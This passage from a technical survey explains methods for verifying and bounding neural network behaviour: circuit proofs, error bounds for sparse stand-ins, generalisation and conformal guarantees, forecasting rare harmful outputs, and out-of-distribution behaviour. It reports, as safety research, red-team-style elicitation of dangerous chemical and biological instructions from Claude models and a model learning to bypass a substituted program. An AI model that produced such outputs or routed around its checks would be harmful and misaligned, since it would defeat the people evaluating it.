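There are so few inputs that running the model on all of them would prove the first property. A solver is more useful for the last property, which covers infinitely many possible activations. If the model has no final normalisation step, checking this property takes only a short calculation. Suppose the right token leads the other by 0.3, and the differences between the two tokens' output weights have absolute values that add up to 20. Changing each activation by up to ε can reduce the lead by at most 20ε, so the model still chooses the right token as long as ε is below 0.015.

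Somani then moved to a model the size of GPT-2 small. He used piecewise-linear attention and activation functions and removed the normalisation layers, which raised the loss by 0.0087. He also replaced some attention heads with short programs. In the smaller model, training after such a replacement had restored performance on the task, but the model had learned to bypass the program. In the larger model, he therefore froze every parameter outside the program heads' connections so that training could not create a new bypass.

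The final quotation-mark circuit has three connections and satisfies all four properties on 1,280 prompts. The full check takes 67 seconds. The proof applies to a model that Somani modified to make the proof possible, and he has a counterexample outside those prompts. Small circuits don't always exist. The bracket task needs the same kind of algorithm with different characters, but its circuit was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads.

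### Bounding the gap between a layer and its sparse stand-in

Explanations of large language models often describe a sparse substitute for part of the model, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. A transcoder uses a few active features to imitate the small feed-forward network inside a layer. If the substitute behaves differently from the part it replaces, its features may be a poor guide to the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds how large this difference can be.

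They begin with attacks on stand-ins for five families of open models. They build the input sets from rewordings of a sentence, ranging from a single synonym to a full rephrasing. Many of the most active features could disappear even within the set for minor changes. However, the attacks search a box around the activations of the rewordings, and a harmful point in that box may not correspond to any possible sentence. The underlying model's behaviour may also have changed, since GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21 percent of the minor rewordings.

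To measure the stand-in's own error, Ladner and Althoff look for the smallest δ such that each output of the stand-in is within δ of the layer's everywhere in the box. They bound the difference between the outputs directly. In the two-unit example, suppose the stand-in for y is 2·ReLU(x1). Around (0.5, 0.25), if each input can move by up to 0.1, both outputs lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Bounding them separately would allow a difference of 0.4, but both formulas are 2x1 there, so subtracting them first gives zero. At (0, 1), the same stand-in is wrong by 1, so a small error in one region doesn't imply a small error in another.

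Each stand-in for GPT-2 has 24,576 features, while the layer's representation has 768 numbers. Bounding all the features in the usual way would require very large matrices. Because the stand-in has only one nonlinear layer, Ladner and Althoff can bound that layer first and multiply the surrounding matrices together, which reduces the computation for this part by a factor of 32. A typical check on a laptop takes 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer.

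The test set contains 200 sentences. For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified gap is typically below 1. The gap grows in later layers, and so does the largest error that an attack can find. Loose bounds can't be the only reason for this growth, because an attack demonstrates an actual error. Transcoders generally have larger gaps than autoencoders, probably because they reproduce a more complicated computation.

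Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder with a loss that also penalises the size of the set of possible errors. This reduced the certified gap by about 90 percent. It also made the features sparser, with an average of 13.9 active on an unchanged sentence, down from 74.4. Reconstruction of those sentences became slightly worse.

The gap is still large. With the default settings, the median bound after retraining was about 50, and it exceeded 870 for a quarter of the sentences. The benefit also depends on the size of the box. When every activation could change by up to 0.1, retraining lowered the median bound from 320 to 95. At 0.01, it raised the bound from 11 to 30.

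The method can also prove that a feature remains among the 20 strongest, by showing that fewer than 20 other features could reach its lowest possible value. After retraining, it could prove this for only 2 or 3 of the original top 20. More may remain in practice, since this count is a guaranteed minimum. But readers can't assume that most of the features listed for one sentence also apply to a reworded version.

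These results cover one layer at a time. To prove something about the whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block on a set of inputs and showing that its outputs always fall within the set verified for the next block. If the first block's outputs could lie anywhere between −5 and 5, but the second block's proof covered only −1 to 1, the two proofs couldn't be combined. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the current sets are about five times too small. Enlarging them would loosen the bounds there and could require larger sets in every later layer. Using more computation or retraining the model might help.

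Ladner and Althoff also verified an autoencoder with 131,072 features for Llama 3.2 1B, so a large dictionary doesn't prevent checks on single layers. But even a stand-in that matches a layer's output perfectly could lack a separate, readable feature for a concept that someone needs to monitor.

### Translating a transformer into an automaton

Another proposal replaces the network with a weighted automaton, a type of model with established verification tools. The automaton has a finite number of states and reads a text one token at a time. Each token has a matrix that updates the weights on the states, and the final weights determine a number for the text, such as its probability.

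*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to translate a transformer with one attention layer into a recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size memory at every token. Attention is a weighted average, so the recurrent network can compute it by keeping a running total of the weighted values and another of the weights. The construction uses the last token's query from the beginning, so if the last token weren't known in advance, the network would need a separate pair of totals for every possible last token.

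The next step is to build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the recurrent network's output for the combined text. For instance, if the output is the number of times the letter a appears, each entry is the count in the beginning plus the count in the ending. This table has rank two, so an automaton with two states can reproduce it exactly. For other functions, the method keeps only the strongest components of the table and bounds the error.

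The table is far too large for a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 2.5 billion two-token beginnings and as many endings, so the table has more than 6 × 10^18 entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially with length, and they have not tested the method on a real transformer. They also describe a statistical test of whether a model's texts follow nearly the same distribution as a known automaton. That test needs only samples from the model, but the number of samples also grows exponentially with length.

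### Networks designed to be readable

Researchers can train a transformer with simpler connections instead of explaining an ordinary one afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to zero. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits they extracted were roughly 16 times smaller than those from dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Disabling the few units in a circuit severely reduced performance on its task, which showed that the model depended on them. Including more connections could make the circuits more accurate.

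*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests explanations of single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an explanation that passes, which isn't true of dense models.

Both papers rely on experiments, not proofs, but sparse weights should make proofs easier. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs, each with an error of up to 0.01 and a weight of about 0.03. In the worst case, the errors all push the output in the same direction and add up to about 0.3. A unit with only four nonzero weights of 0.5 has a weight vector of about the same Euclidean length, but its worst-case error is 0.02. A proof has to allow for unexplained errors adding up in this way, and a unit with fewer connections has fewer of them.

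A sparse model's circuits don't automatically explain an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues therefore train a sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps that convert between its activations and those of a dense model. A guarantee about the sparse model would apply to the dense model only if someone also bounded the error of the bridges, which is the same problem as bounding the error of a sparse stand-in.

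### What separates these proofs from large models

Zhang and colleagues had to drop most of the terms in their expressions for GPT-2. More computing power would let them keep more terms and tighten the bounds. But checking one layer's stand-in already takes only minutes on a laptop. Faster hardware wouldn't make it possible to prove that the errors in the later layers are small, because attacks have already demonstrated real errors there.

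Specifying the property to prove is a more serious problem. "Returns the largest of four numbers" has an exact definition, but "answers honestly" does not. Comparing a circuit or a stand-in with the original model needs no such definition, but it only shows that two computations agree. If the model behaves badly, a faithful stand-in will too. To use the stand-in to prevent harm, someone still has to identify which features matter and decide what the model should do when they are active.

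The main obstacle seems to be missing structure. Gross and colleagues studied a task that was completely defined and small enough for brute force, yet the proofs that used the most explanation lost at least 30 percentage points of accuracy. The unexplained parts of the models had little effect in practice, but the proofs had to treat them as potentially harmful. In a large language model, people understand a much smaller share of the computation, and such errors can grow through many more layers. Training models with simpler internal structure may therefore help this kind of proof more than making verifiers faster, provided the models remain capable enough to be useful.

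## Predicting errors on new inputs of the familiar kind

When a network is too large to verify, or nobody can define its task exactly, the main evidence that it works is a test set. Suppose a network makes no mistakes on n independent test inputs from the same source as the inputs it will receive in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, so with 95 percent confidence the failure rate is below

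3/n

A thousand tests without a failure put the failure rate below 0.3 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million such tests, and even at one in a million, a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures.

The rule also requires that nobody used the test inputs to train or choose the network. Suppose that 1,000 networks each fail on 2 percent of inputs and someone tests them all on the same 300. Two or three will probably make no errors by luck, and the rule would wrongly put their failure rates below 1 percent.

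### Why the architecture predicts so little

Training examples cannot serve as a test set, because training selects the network to fit them. Classical learning theory tries to bound the generalisation gap, which is the error rate on new inputs minus the error rate on the training examples. Its main tool, uniform convergence, bounds the gap for every network that training might select. If there are k possible networks and n training examples, then with 95 percent confidence none of them has a gap larger than

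√((ln k + 3) / (2n))

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) that a measure of flexibility called capacity replaces the count for infinite collections. In neural networks, capacity grows with the number of weights.

Modern networks have far too many weights for this to work. One image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters of 32 bits each has about 2^(53 million) possible settings. With 50,000 training images, the formula allows a gap of 19. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out.

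Training might reach only a small and simple part of this collection, and then a much smaller k would be enough. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training that same classifier on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. It fitted 100 percent of the training images both times. Test accuracy was 85.75 percent with the true labels and 9.78 percent with the random ones, about what guessing among ten classes would give. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20 percent of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

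A bound that depends only on the architecture, the training procedure and the number of examples must also hold for random labels, so it has to allow a gap of about 90 percentage points even for the true labels, where the gap was 14. Regularisation (techniques that discourage complicated solutions) doesn't explain the difference either, since adding weight decay and randomly cropped images raised test accuracy only to 89.05 percent.

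Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that much simpler models behave the same way. A polynomial of degree 150, with a heavier penalty on higher powers, fits simple patterns sensibly and can also fit pure noise. He thinks the key is that a flexible model is biased toward simple solutions when the data allow them. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that an individual model is simple only relative to a chosen way of describing it. They know of no theorem that links such simplicity to a small gap between training and test error, whereas the classical theorems concern the capacity of a whole collection of models.

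### The case against uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that uniform convergence can fail even when it is applied only to networks that training produces from real data. Restricting it in this way is a natural response to the random-label experiment.

They trained five-layer networks on different numbers of MNIST digits. With ten times as many training images, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but two well-known bounds on the gap rose by a factor of nearly 5. The bounds depend on the size of the weights, which grew with the amount of data. (With larger batches of examples per training step, the bounds behaved better.)

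They also prove that uniform convergence fails in certain cases. In a simplified version of their linear example, each input has one useful coordinate, equal to 0.1 times its label (1 or −1), and 40,000 coordinates of random noise, whose squares add up to about 2. Training on 100 examples sets the weights to the sum of each input times its label. On a new input, the useful coordinate moves the output by 1 in the right direction and the noise typically moves it by about 0.1, so the classifier is almost always right.

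If the sign of all the noise in the training examples is reversed, the classifier gets all 100 wrong. The useful coordinate still contributes 1, but the noise contributes about −2, because the weights contain a copy of each example's original noise. The reversed set is just as likely to be drawn as the original, so for nearly every possible training set, some classifier with almost no true error misclassifies every example in it. A bound that covers all these classifiers must therefore allow a gap close to 1 between training error and true error, even though each classifier generalises almost perfectly.

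The result applies only to particular examples and to training without explicit regularisation. Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work with weight decay, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats this exception.

### Double descent

Classical theory suggests that as a model grows, its test error should fall, then rise once the model starts to fit noise. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues reported that in several kinds of model, test error peaked near the size at which the model could just fit every training example, then fell again as the model grew further.

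A linear model shows how extra parameters can help. Suppose the only training example has one feature with value 0.1 and a label of 1. The weight must be 10, and an error of 0.1 in the label would change it by 1. If the example has a second feature with value 1, many pairs of weights fit it. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest pair, about 0.1 and 0.99, and the same label error changes each weight by less than 0.1.

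The 2023 lectures *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* estimate that researchers understand about 95 percent of double descent. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, a 2023 study by Curth and others showed that for several methods the second fall in test error disappears if model size is measured by the effective number of parameters, but the study did not examine deep networks.

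It is less clear when a perfect fit to noisy data does no harm. If 10 percent of labels are wrong at random, no model can have an expected error below 10 percent on new labels from the same source. A network that fits every training label therefore has an expected test error at least 10 points above its training error, however much data it is trained on, and its training error of zero can't be used to predict its test error.

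### Bounds from compression

Uniform convergence treats all networks in a collection alike. Another kind of bound gives some of them preference before training starts. If a network fits into a file of C bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error on new inputs ≤ training error + √((C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The proof divides the accepted risk δ among all possible networks in advance, giving larger shares to those with shorter files. With 50,000 training examples, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes has a gap of at most 24 percentage points between its training error and its error on new inputs. Even a network with no training errors would have to compress to about 14 kilobytes or less for the bound to guarantee that it beats random guessing among ten classes. The classifier with 1.65 million parameters takes up 6.6 megabytes uncompressed.

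This bound can differ between networks trained on true labels and those trained on random ones. Fifty thousand random labels contain about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes, and a network that has memorised them can't normally be compressed below that size, so its bound is vacuous, as it should be. A network that has learned real patterns may compress much further.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a random choice among similar networks. They replace the file length with a measure of how much Q, the distribution of trained networks, differs from P, a distribution fixed in advance. Suppose P allows a weight to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the network works equally well for any value in a range of width 0.25. Specifying that range takes 3 bits, compared with 32 for an exact value. The guarantee covers the average error of networks drawn from Q.

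These bounds link short network files to small gaps between training error and error on new inputs, and Wilson regards them as a formal explanation of why large networks generalise. But they hold for any coding chosen before training, including one that gives complicated networks short files. They leave unexplained why networks with short files in the codings people use can classify real photographs.

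### Language models

Language models are harder to bound because successive tokens are not independent and the usual loss has no upper limit. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first bounds better than random guessing, but it treated whole documents as data points and required extreme compression of the model. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counted tokens instead and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

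Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the method. They keep every context in the training text, imagine drawing a fresh next token from the true distribution, and bound the average loss on such tokens. For a typical model with 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per compressed parameter, they estimate that this loss exceeds the training loss by at most 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound is around 3.8 nats. A loss of 3.8 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 45 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for the training loss and 50,000 for random guessing.

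The bound is informative, but it is nearly twice the training loss, while the measured gap between training and test loss is usually tiny. The bound gets tighter for larger models because their loss varies less from token to token and compression harms them less.

Bounds based on internal features are looser so far. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the parameter count with a feature count. Its best bounds are 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.62 for random guessing, and 13.60 for Gemma-2B, compared with 17.97. With less calibration data, the GPT-2 bound becomes vacuous. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses interval bounds, and its results loosen with depth, as interval bounds usually do. One of its tests covers only a small classifier trained on top of a language model to detect hate speech.

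We can infer little about a single answer from any of these bounds. If one token in a million is disastrously wrong and that adds 14 nats to its loss, the average loss rises by only 0.000014 nats. Finzi and colleagues' bound applies to contexts from the training text, whereas a deployed model continues new prompts and its own earlier output. The loss measures how well a model predicts text, so a model can score well by predicting a common falsehood.

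### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, provides a guarantee for individual predictions without explaining the network. For each input, it returns a set of possible answers, and it limits how often these sets miss the right one.

Suppose a classifier gives each class a probability, and we score a class as 1 minus its probability. We compute the score of the correct class for each of 99 labelled examples not used in training, then sort these scores. If the 90th smallest is 0.8, we return every class that scores at most 0.8 on a new input, which means every class with a probability of at least 0.2. If the classifier gives 0.6 to "dog", 0.3 to "wolf" and 0.1 to "cat", the answer is "dog or wolf".

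The set contains the right class with a probability of at least 90 percent. If we rank the new example's score with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee holds for any classifier, but a poor one will produce large sets.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 examples is equally likely. Independent examples from one source satisfy this. The guarantee does not apply if the new input comes from a different source.

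Even when the assumption holds, the 90 percent coverage is an average over inputs and over the choice of calibration examples. If 80 percent of inputs are easy and always covered, coverage on the rest could be as low as 50 percent. Also, with fewer than 999,999 calibration examples, the method can limit misses to one in a million only by returning every class every time.

### Extrapolating from the worst of many samples

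A language model may answer billions of queries, far more than anyone can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to forecast failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. It measures each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response shows a certain unwanted behaviour. A query can have a measurable probability of 1 in 10,000 even if it has never produced the behaviour.

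The method assumes that for the riskiest queries, the negative logarithm of this probability follows a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the negative logarithm is 16 for the riskiest query in a hundred (a probability of about 1 in 9 million) and 8 for the riskiest in a thousand (about 1 in 3,000). If it halves with every tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2 for the riskiest query in 100,000, a probability of 14 percent. The method fits the power law to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

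In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four Claude models. On average, their forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous kind of error, and the simpler method made them 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for theirs.

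Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole responses and looked for a key word. In that test, the forecasts correctly predicted 75 percent of the time that the highest probability would exceed one half.

The forecasts use ten data points, so they are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. The largest deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, and all queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their queries after seeing what works.

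Sampling many responses to every query takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each query, then forecasts the worst case among new queries. For instance, if one query in 10,000 exceeds some level of risk, the chance of at least one such query in 10,000 is 63 percent.

### Estimating what sampling never finds

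Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction on random inputs. To establish the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input, and they chose target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

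Importance sampling makes a rare event more common in the samples and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a model ranks a certain output token highest only if three particular input tokens occur together, and each occurs independently with a probability of 1/1,000. The event has a probability of one in a billion. If the method raises each input token's probability to 1/2, the event occurs in one sample out of eight on average. Each occurrence is then weighted by (2/1,000)^3, or 8 in a billion, so the average is still one in a billion.

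Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of an event that never occurs in the samples. One version splits each sample's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. If the event requires an unusual value in both parts, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the real samples will probably contain no examples, but the artificial ones will contain about 43. This gives the right estimate of 1 in 100 million, provided that the parts are independent.

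Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall, and the combination method came second. Fitting a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score was barely better than always giving the same estimate. The experiments covered only single tokens and inputs whose tokens were independent of one another, not the long sequences of actions that people worry about.

Both approaches can fail badly on very rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest targets, so its estimate is zero. Extrapolation tends to give estimates that are too high, because uncorrelated activations need not be independent. The paper proposes a scoring rule for comparing such estimates and a method that breaks a rare event into steps. For example, a probability of 1 in 100 million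 can be written as the product of four conditional probabilities of 1 in 100, each much easier to estimate.

Wu and Hilton still want alternatives to importance sampling because finding an input that triggers an output can be much harder than estimating the output's probability. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a given 256-bit hash is infeasible, but we can easily estimate the probability of that hash as about 1 in 2^256.

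### Reading averages from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, has since made it a goal to beat random sampling, as its *Competing with sampling* explains. The center makes its estimates from the network's weights, without running the network on any input.

The two-unit example network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), shows the principle. If x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables, both pre-activations are normal with variance 2. Each ReLU then has an average output of √2/√(2π), or about 0.564, so the average of y is exactly 2/√π, or about 1.128. Estimating this average from 100 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.12. In deeper layers, the pre-activations are no longer exactly normal, so the method also has to track how they deviate from a normal distribution.

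Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports results for ReLU networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer. In some cases, mechanistic estimation was as accurate as sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. It sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, with an error below 30 percent. However, it often took longer to run than sampling because its implementation was not optimised for the hardware.

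The method does not yet work on trained networks. Training can make particular deviations from the normal distribution important, and the Alignment Research Center hopes to track these deviations as they arise. The method also breaks down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the center to improve it. The inputs so far are random numbers, and the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists handling real inputs, such as messages to ChatGPT, among the unsolved problems.

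### Is a predictive theory forming?

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory they call learning mechanics is emerging. Like parts of physics, it would predict measurable quantities without following every detail. Researchers can test its predictions unusually well because they can record every weight and activation during training.

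Scaling laws are among the best evidence for this view. Finzi and colleagues give the usual form for language models:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. Researchers estimate the other constants from many training runs and can use them to predict the loss of a larger model. If α were 1/3, eight times as many parameters would halve the second term. Simon and colleagues also point to simplified networks with exact solutions, limits such as infinite width, methods for transferring training settings from small models to large ones, and patterns that recur across models.

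Simon and colleagues themselves describe current understanding as primitive and say that theory plays little role in everyday practice. Finzi and colleagues note that the reasons for the power law are not yet well understood. Simon and colleagues also count the neural feature ansatz among their simple empirical laws, although the two-unit example network violates it. They expect exceptions in small or handcrafted networks, so anyone relying on the law must first establish where it holds. The lack of a simple description of real data is another obstacle.

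The scaling laws make a theory of average behaviour plausible, but predicting rare failures is a different task. Simon and colleagues explicitly favour accurate average-case predictions over worst-case bounds. They list rigorous foundations for AI safety as a goal, but a forecast of a model's average loss doesn't identify the prompts it will fail on.

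## How networks behave on inputs unlike their training data

A network's error rate on a test set estimates how often it will err on other inputs from the same source. Researchers use the term out-of-distribution for inputs from any other source, such as scans from another hospital's machine or prompts on a subject that never came up in training. Some of a ReLU network's behaviour on such inputs follows from its architecture alone.

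### Straight lines far from the data

As an input moves away from the origin along a ray, the output of a ReLU network eventually follows a single affine formula. The network has finitely many linear regions, and each is convex, so a ray that leaves a region can't return to it and must eventually stay in one region. In the two-unit example network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the output is 2t at (t, 0) and 0 at (−t, 0) for every positive t.

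This last formula may have little to do with the function's shape near the training data. The tent map applied ten times has 1,024 straight pieces between 0 and 1 but is zero everywhere outside that interval. The map applied once has only two pieces on the interval, and it keeps falling beyond 1, reaching −18 at x = 10.

The argument about regions doesn't show how soon the final line begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it often begins close to the training data. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions, and straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range always explained more than 99 percent of the variation. They also prove that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained in the regime where the neural tangent kernel stays fixed, the slope at distance t along a ray differs from its final value by at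 most a constant divided by t.

Such a network can be right far from its training data only if the correct function is also nearly straight along each ray from the origin. Xu and colleagues' networks failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots. With suitable training settings, they successfully extrapolated the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which bends at zero but is straight along every such ray.

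To extrapolate even a linear function correctly, a network needs training data in every direction. Suppose the right output is 2x1 and all the training examples come from the right-hand triangle of the square, where both units of the two-unit network are on. The network fits every example exactly, but at (−1, 0) it returns 0 instead of −2. Xu and colleagues prove that the kind of network in their theorem converges to the right linear function everywhere as the number of examples grows, provided the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. They suggest that missing directions also explain some failures of image classifiers, for example when the training images show camels only in deserts.

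A designer who knows the form of the answer can build its nonlinear part into the architecture. In a shortest-path problem, the distance to a point is the minimum, over its neighbours, of the neighbour's distance plus the length of the connecting edge. If the architecture takes the minimum, the trained part only has to learn an addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues' networks of this kind predicted well on graphs with sizes and edge lengths absent from the training data. Designers cannot do this for tasks such as recognising a camel, because nobody knows the corresponding formula.

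### Rising confidence and constant answers

A classifier's softmax converts its scores into probabilities, and if the gap between the top score and the others keeps growing along a ray, the highest probability approaches 1. Suppose y is the score for "high" in the two-unit network and the score for "low" is always 0.7. The network assigns "high" a probability of 79 percent at (1, 0) and 99.5 percent at (3, 0). At (10, 0) the probability is within a few billionths of 1, even if the training data never went beyond 1.

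*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this happens along almost every ray, as long as no two classes' scores change at the same rate throughout the last region. That condition fails on the other side of the example, at (−t, 0), where both scores are constant and the network predicts "low" with 67 percent confidence at any distance. Hein and colleagues think such exceptions are very unlikely in normally trained networks. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only moves the problem further out.

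The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum. To find where the problem starts, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a classifier reached 99.9 percent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house-number photographs. Most of the resulting images were outside the valid pixel range, but after they were clipped to that range, the classifiers were still more than 95 percent confident on about 99 percent or more of them.

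*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' predictions often drifted towards a constant answer. This was the answer that would minimise average training loss if the network gave it for every input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, it is a probability of 10 percent for each class. For a network trained to predict a number using squared error, it is the average training label. The trend appeared on eight data sets, in convolutional networks and transformers, and with three loss functions.

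Kang and colleagues' explanation concerns the directions that trained layers amplify. Suppose a layer doubles the first of two activations and multiplies the second by 0.1. A familiar input that produces (1, 0) leaves the layer with length 2. An unfamiliar one that produces (0.2, 0.98) starts with the same length but leaves with length 0.41. If this happens in several layers, little of the input's signal remains and the biases dominate the output. They measured both effects, and found that the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant answer.

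The two findings concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Hein and colleagues scale up an input, while Kang and colleagues, in their theory, limit the input's length and change its pattern. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies every score by 100. If a new pattern produces a gap of only 0.1 between the scores of two classes, the confidence is 52.5 percent. At 100 times the size, the gap is 10 and the confidence exceeds 99.99 percent.

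When inputs stay within the valid pixel range, predictions often drift only part of the way towards a uniform guess. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 95 percent on CIFAR-10 test images, 80 percent on house numbers and 82 percent on noise. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar inputs, as Kang and colleagues would expect, but stayed far above the 10 percent that a uniform guess over ten classes would give.

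Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial examples moved an MNIST classifier's outputs further from the constant and produced larger internal activations than normal. A network that estimates age from photographs of faces gave predictions closer to the average age when the photographs were blurred, but predicted higher ages when they contained speckled noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. In the experiments with product reviews, the unfamiliar set contained only misclassified reviews. This may exaggerate the trend, since classifiers are often less confident when they are wrong.

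Where a network's outputs do drift toward a constant on unfamiliar inputs, a designer can choose the training objective so that the constant is safe. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each action, with 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, always naming the same class earns an average reward of 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5, so the best constant answer is to abstain. These networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in their training data.

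### Shortcuts and fragile features

Training, rather than the architecture, determines which properties of the input a network uses. It selects whatever lowers the loss, and this can include shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not where people want to use the network. One classifier of skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions they suspected of being cancerous. Relying on these marks would improve the classifier's accuracy on a test set from the same clinics.

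Other features predict well on new data too, but tiny changes to the input can reverse them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, count any numerical function f of the input as a feature, whether or not a network represents it. With labels y of 1 and −1, and f shifted so that it averages zero, they call a feature useful if

the average of y·f(x) is positive

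and robustly useful if it stays positive when an attacker may change each x by a small allowed amount.

Suppose an image has a label of 1 or −1, and each of its 1,000 pixels equals 0.01 times the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single pixel is almost useless for predicting the label. The sum of all the pixels averages 10 or −10, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so its sign gives the right label 99.9 percent of the time. If an attacker moves every pixel by 0.02 against the label, which is a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, the sum shifts by 20 and its sign is wrong 99.9 percent of the time.

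To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, picked a new class at random, and changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network put it in that class. They then relabelled the image with the new class. To a person, a picture of a dog still looked like a dog but had the label "ship". A new network trained only on these pictures, and Ilyas and colleagues tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. In a harder version, the new class followed from the old one by a fixed rule, so that everything a person could see in an image pointed consistently to the wrong answer:

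| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Accuracy was above the 10 percent expected from guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the tiny adversarial changes contained information that also applies to real images. This explains why an adversarial example for one network often works on another, since both can learn the same fragile features.

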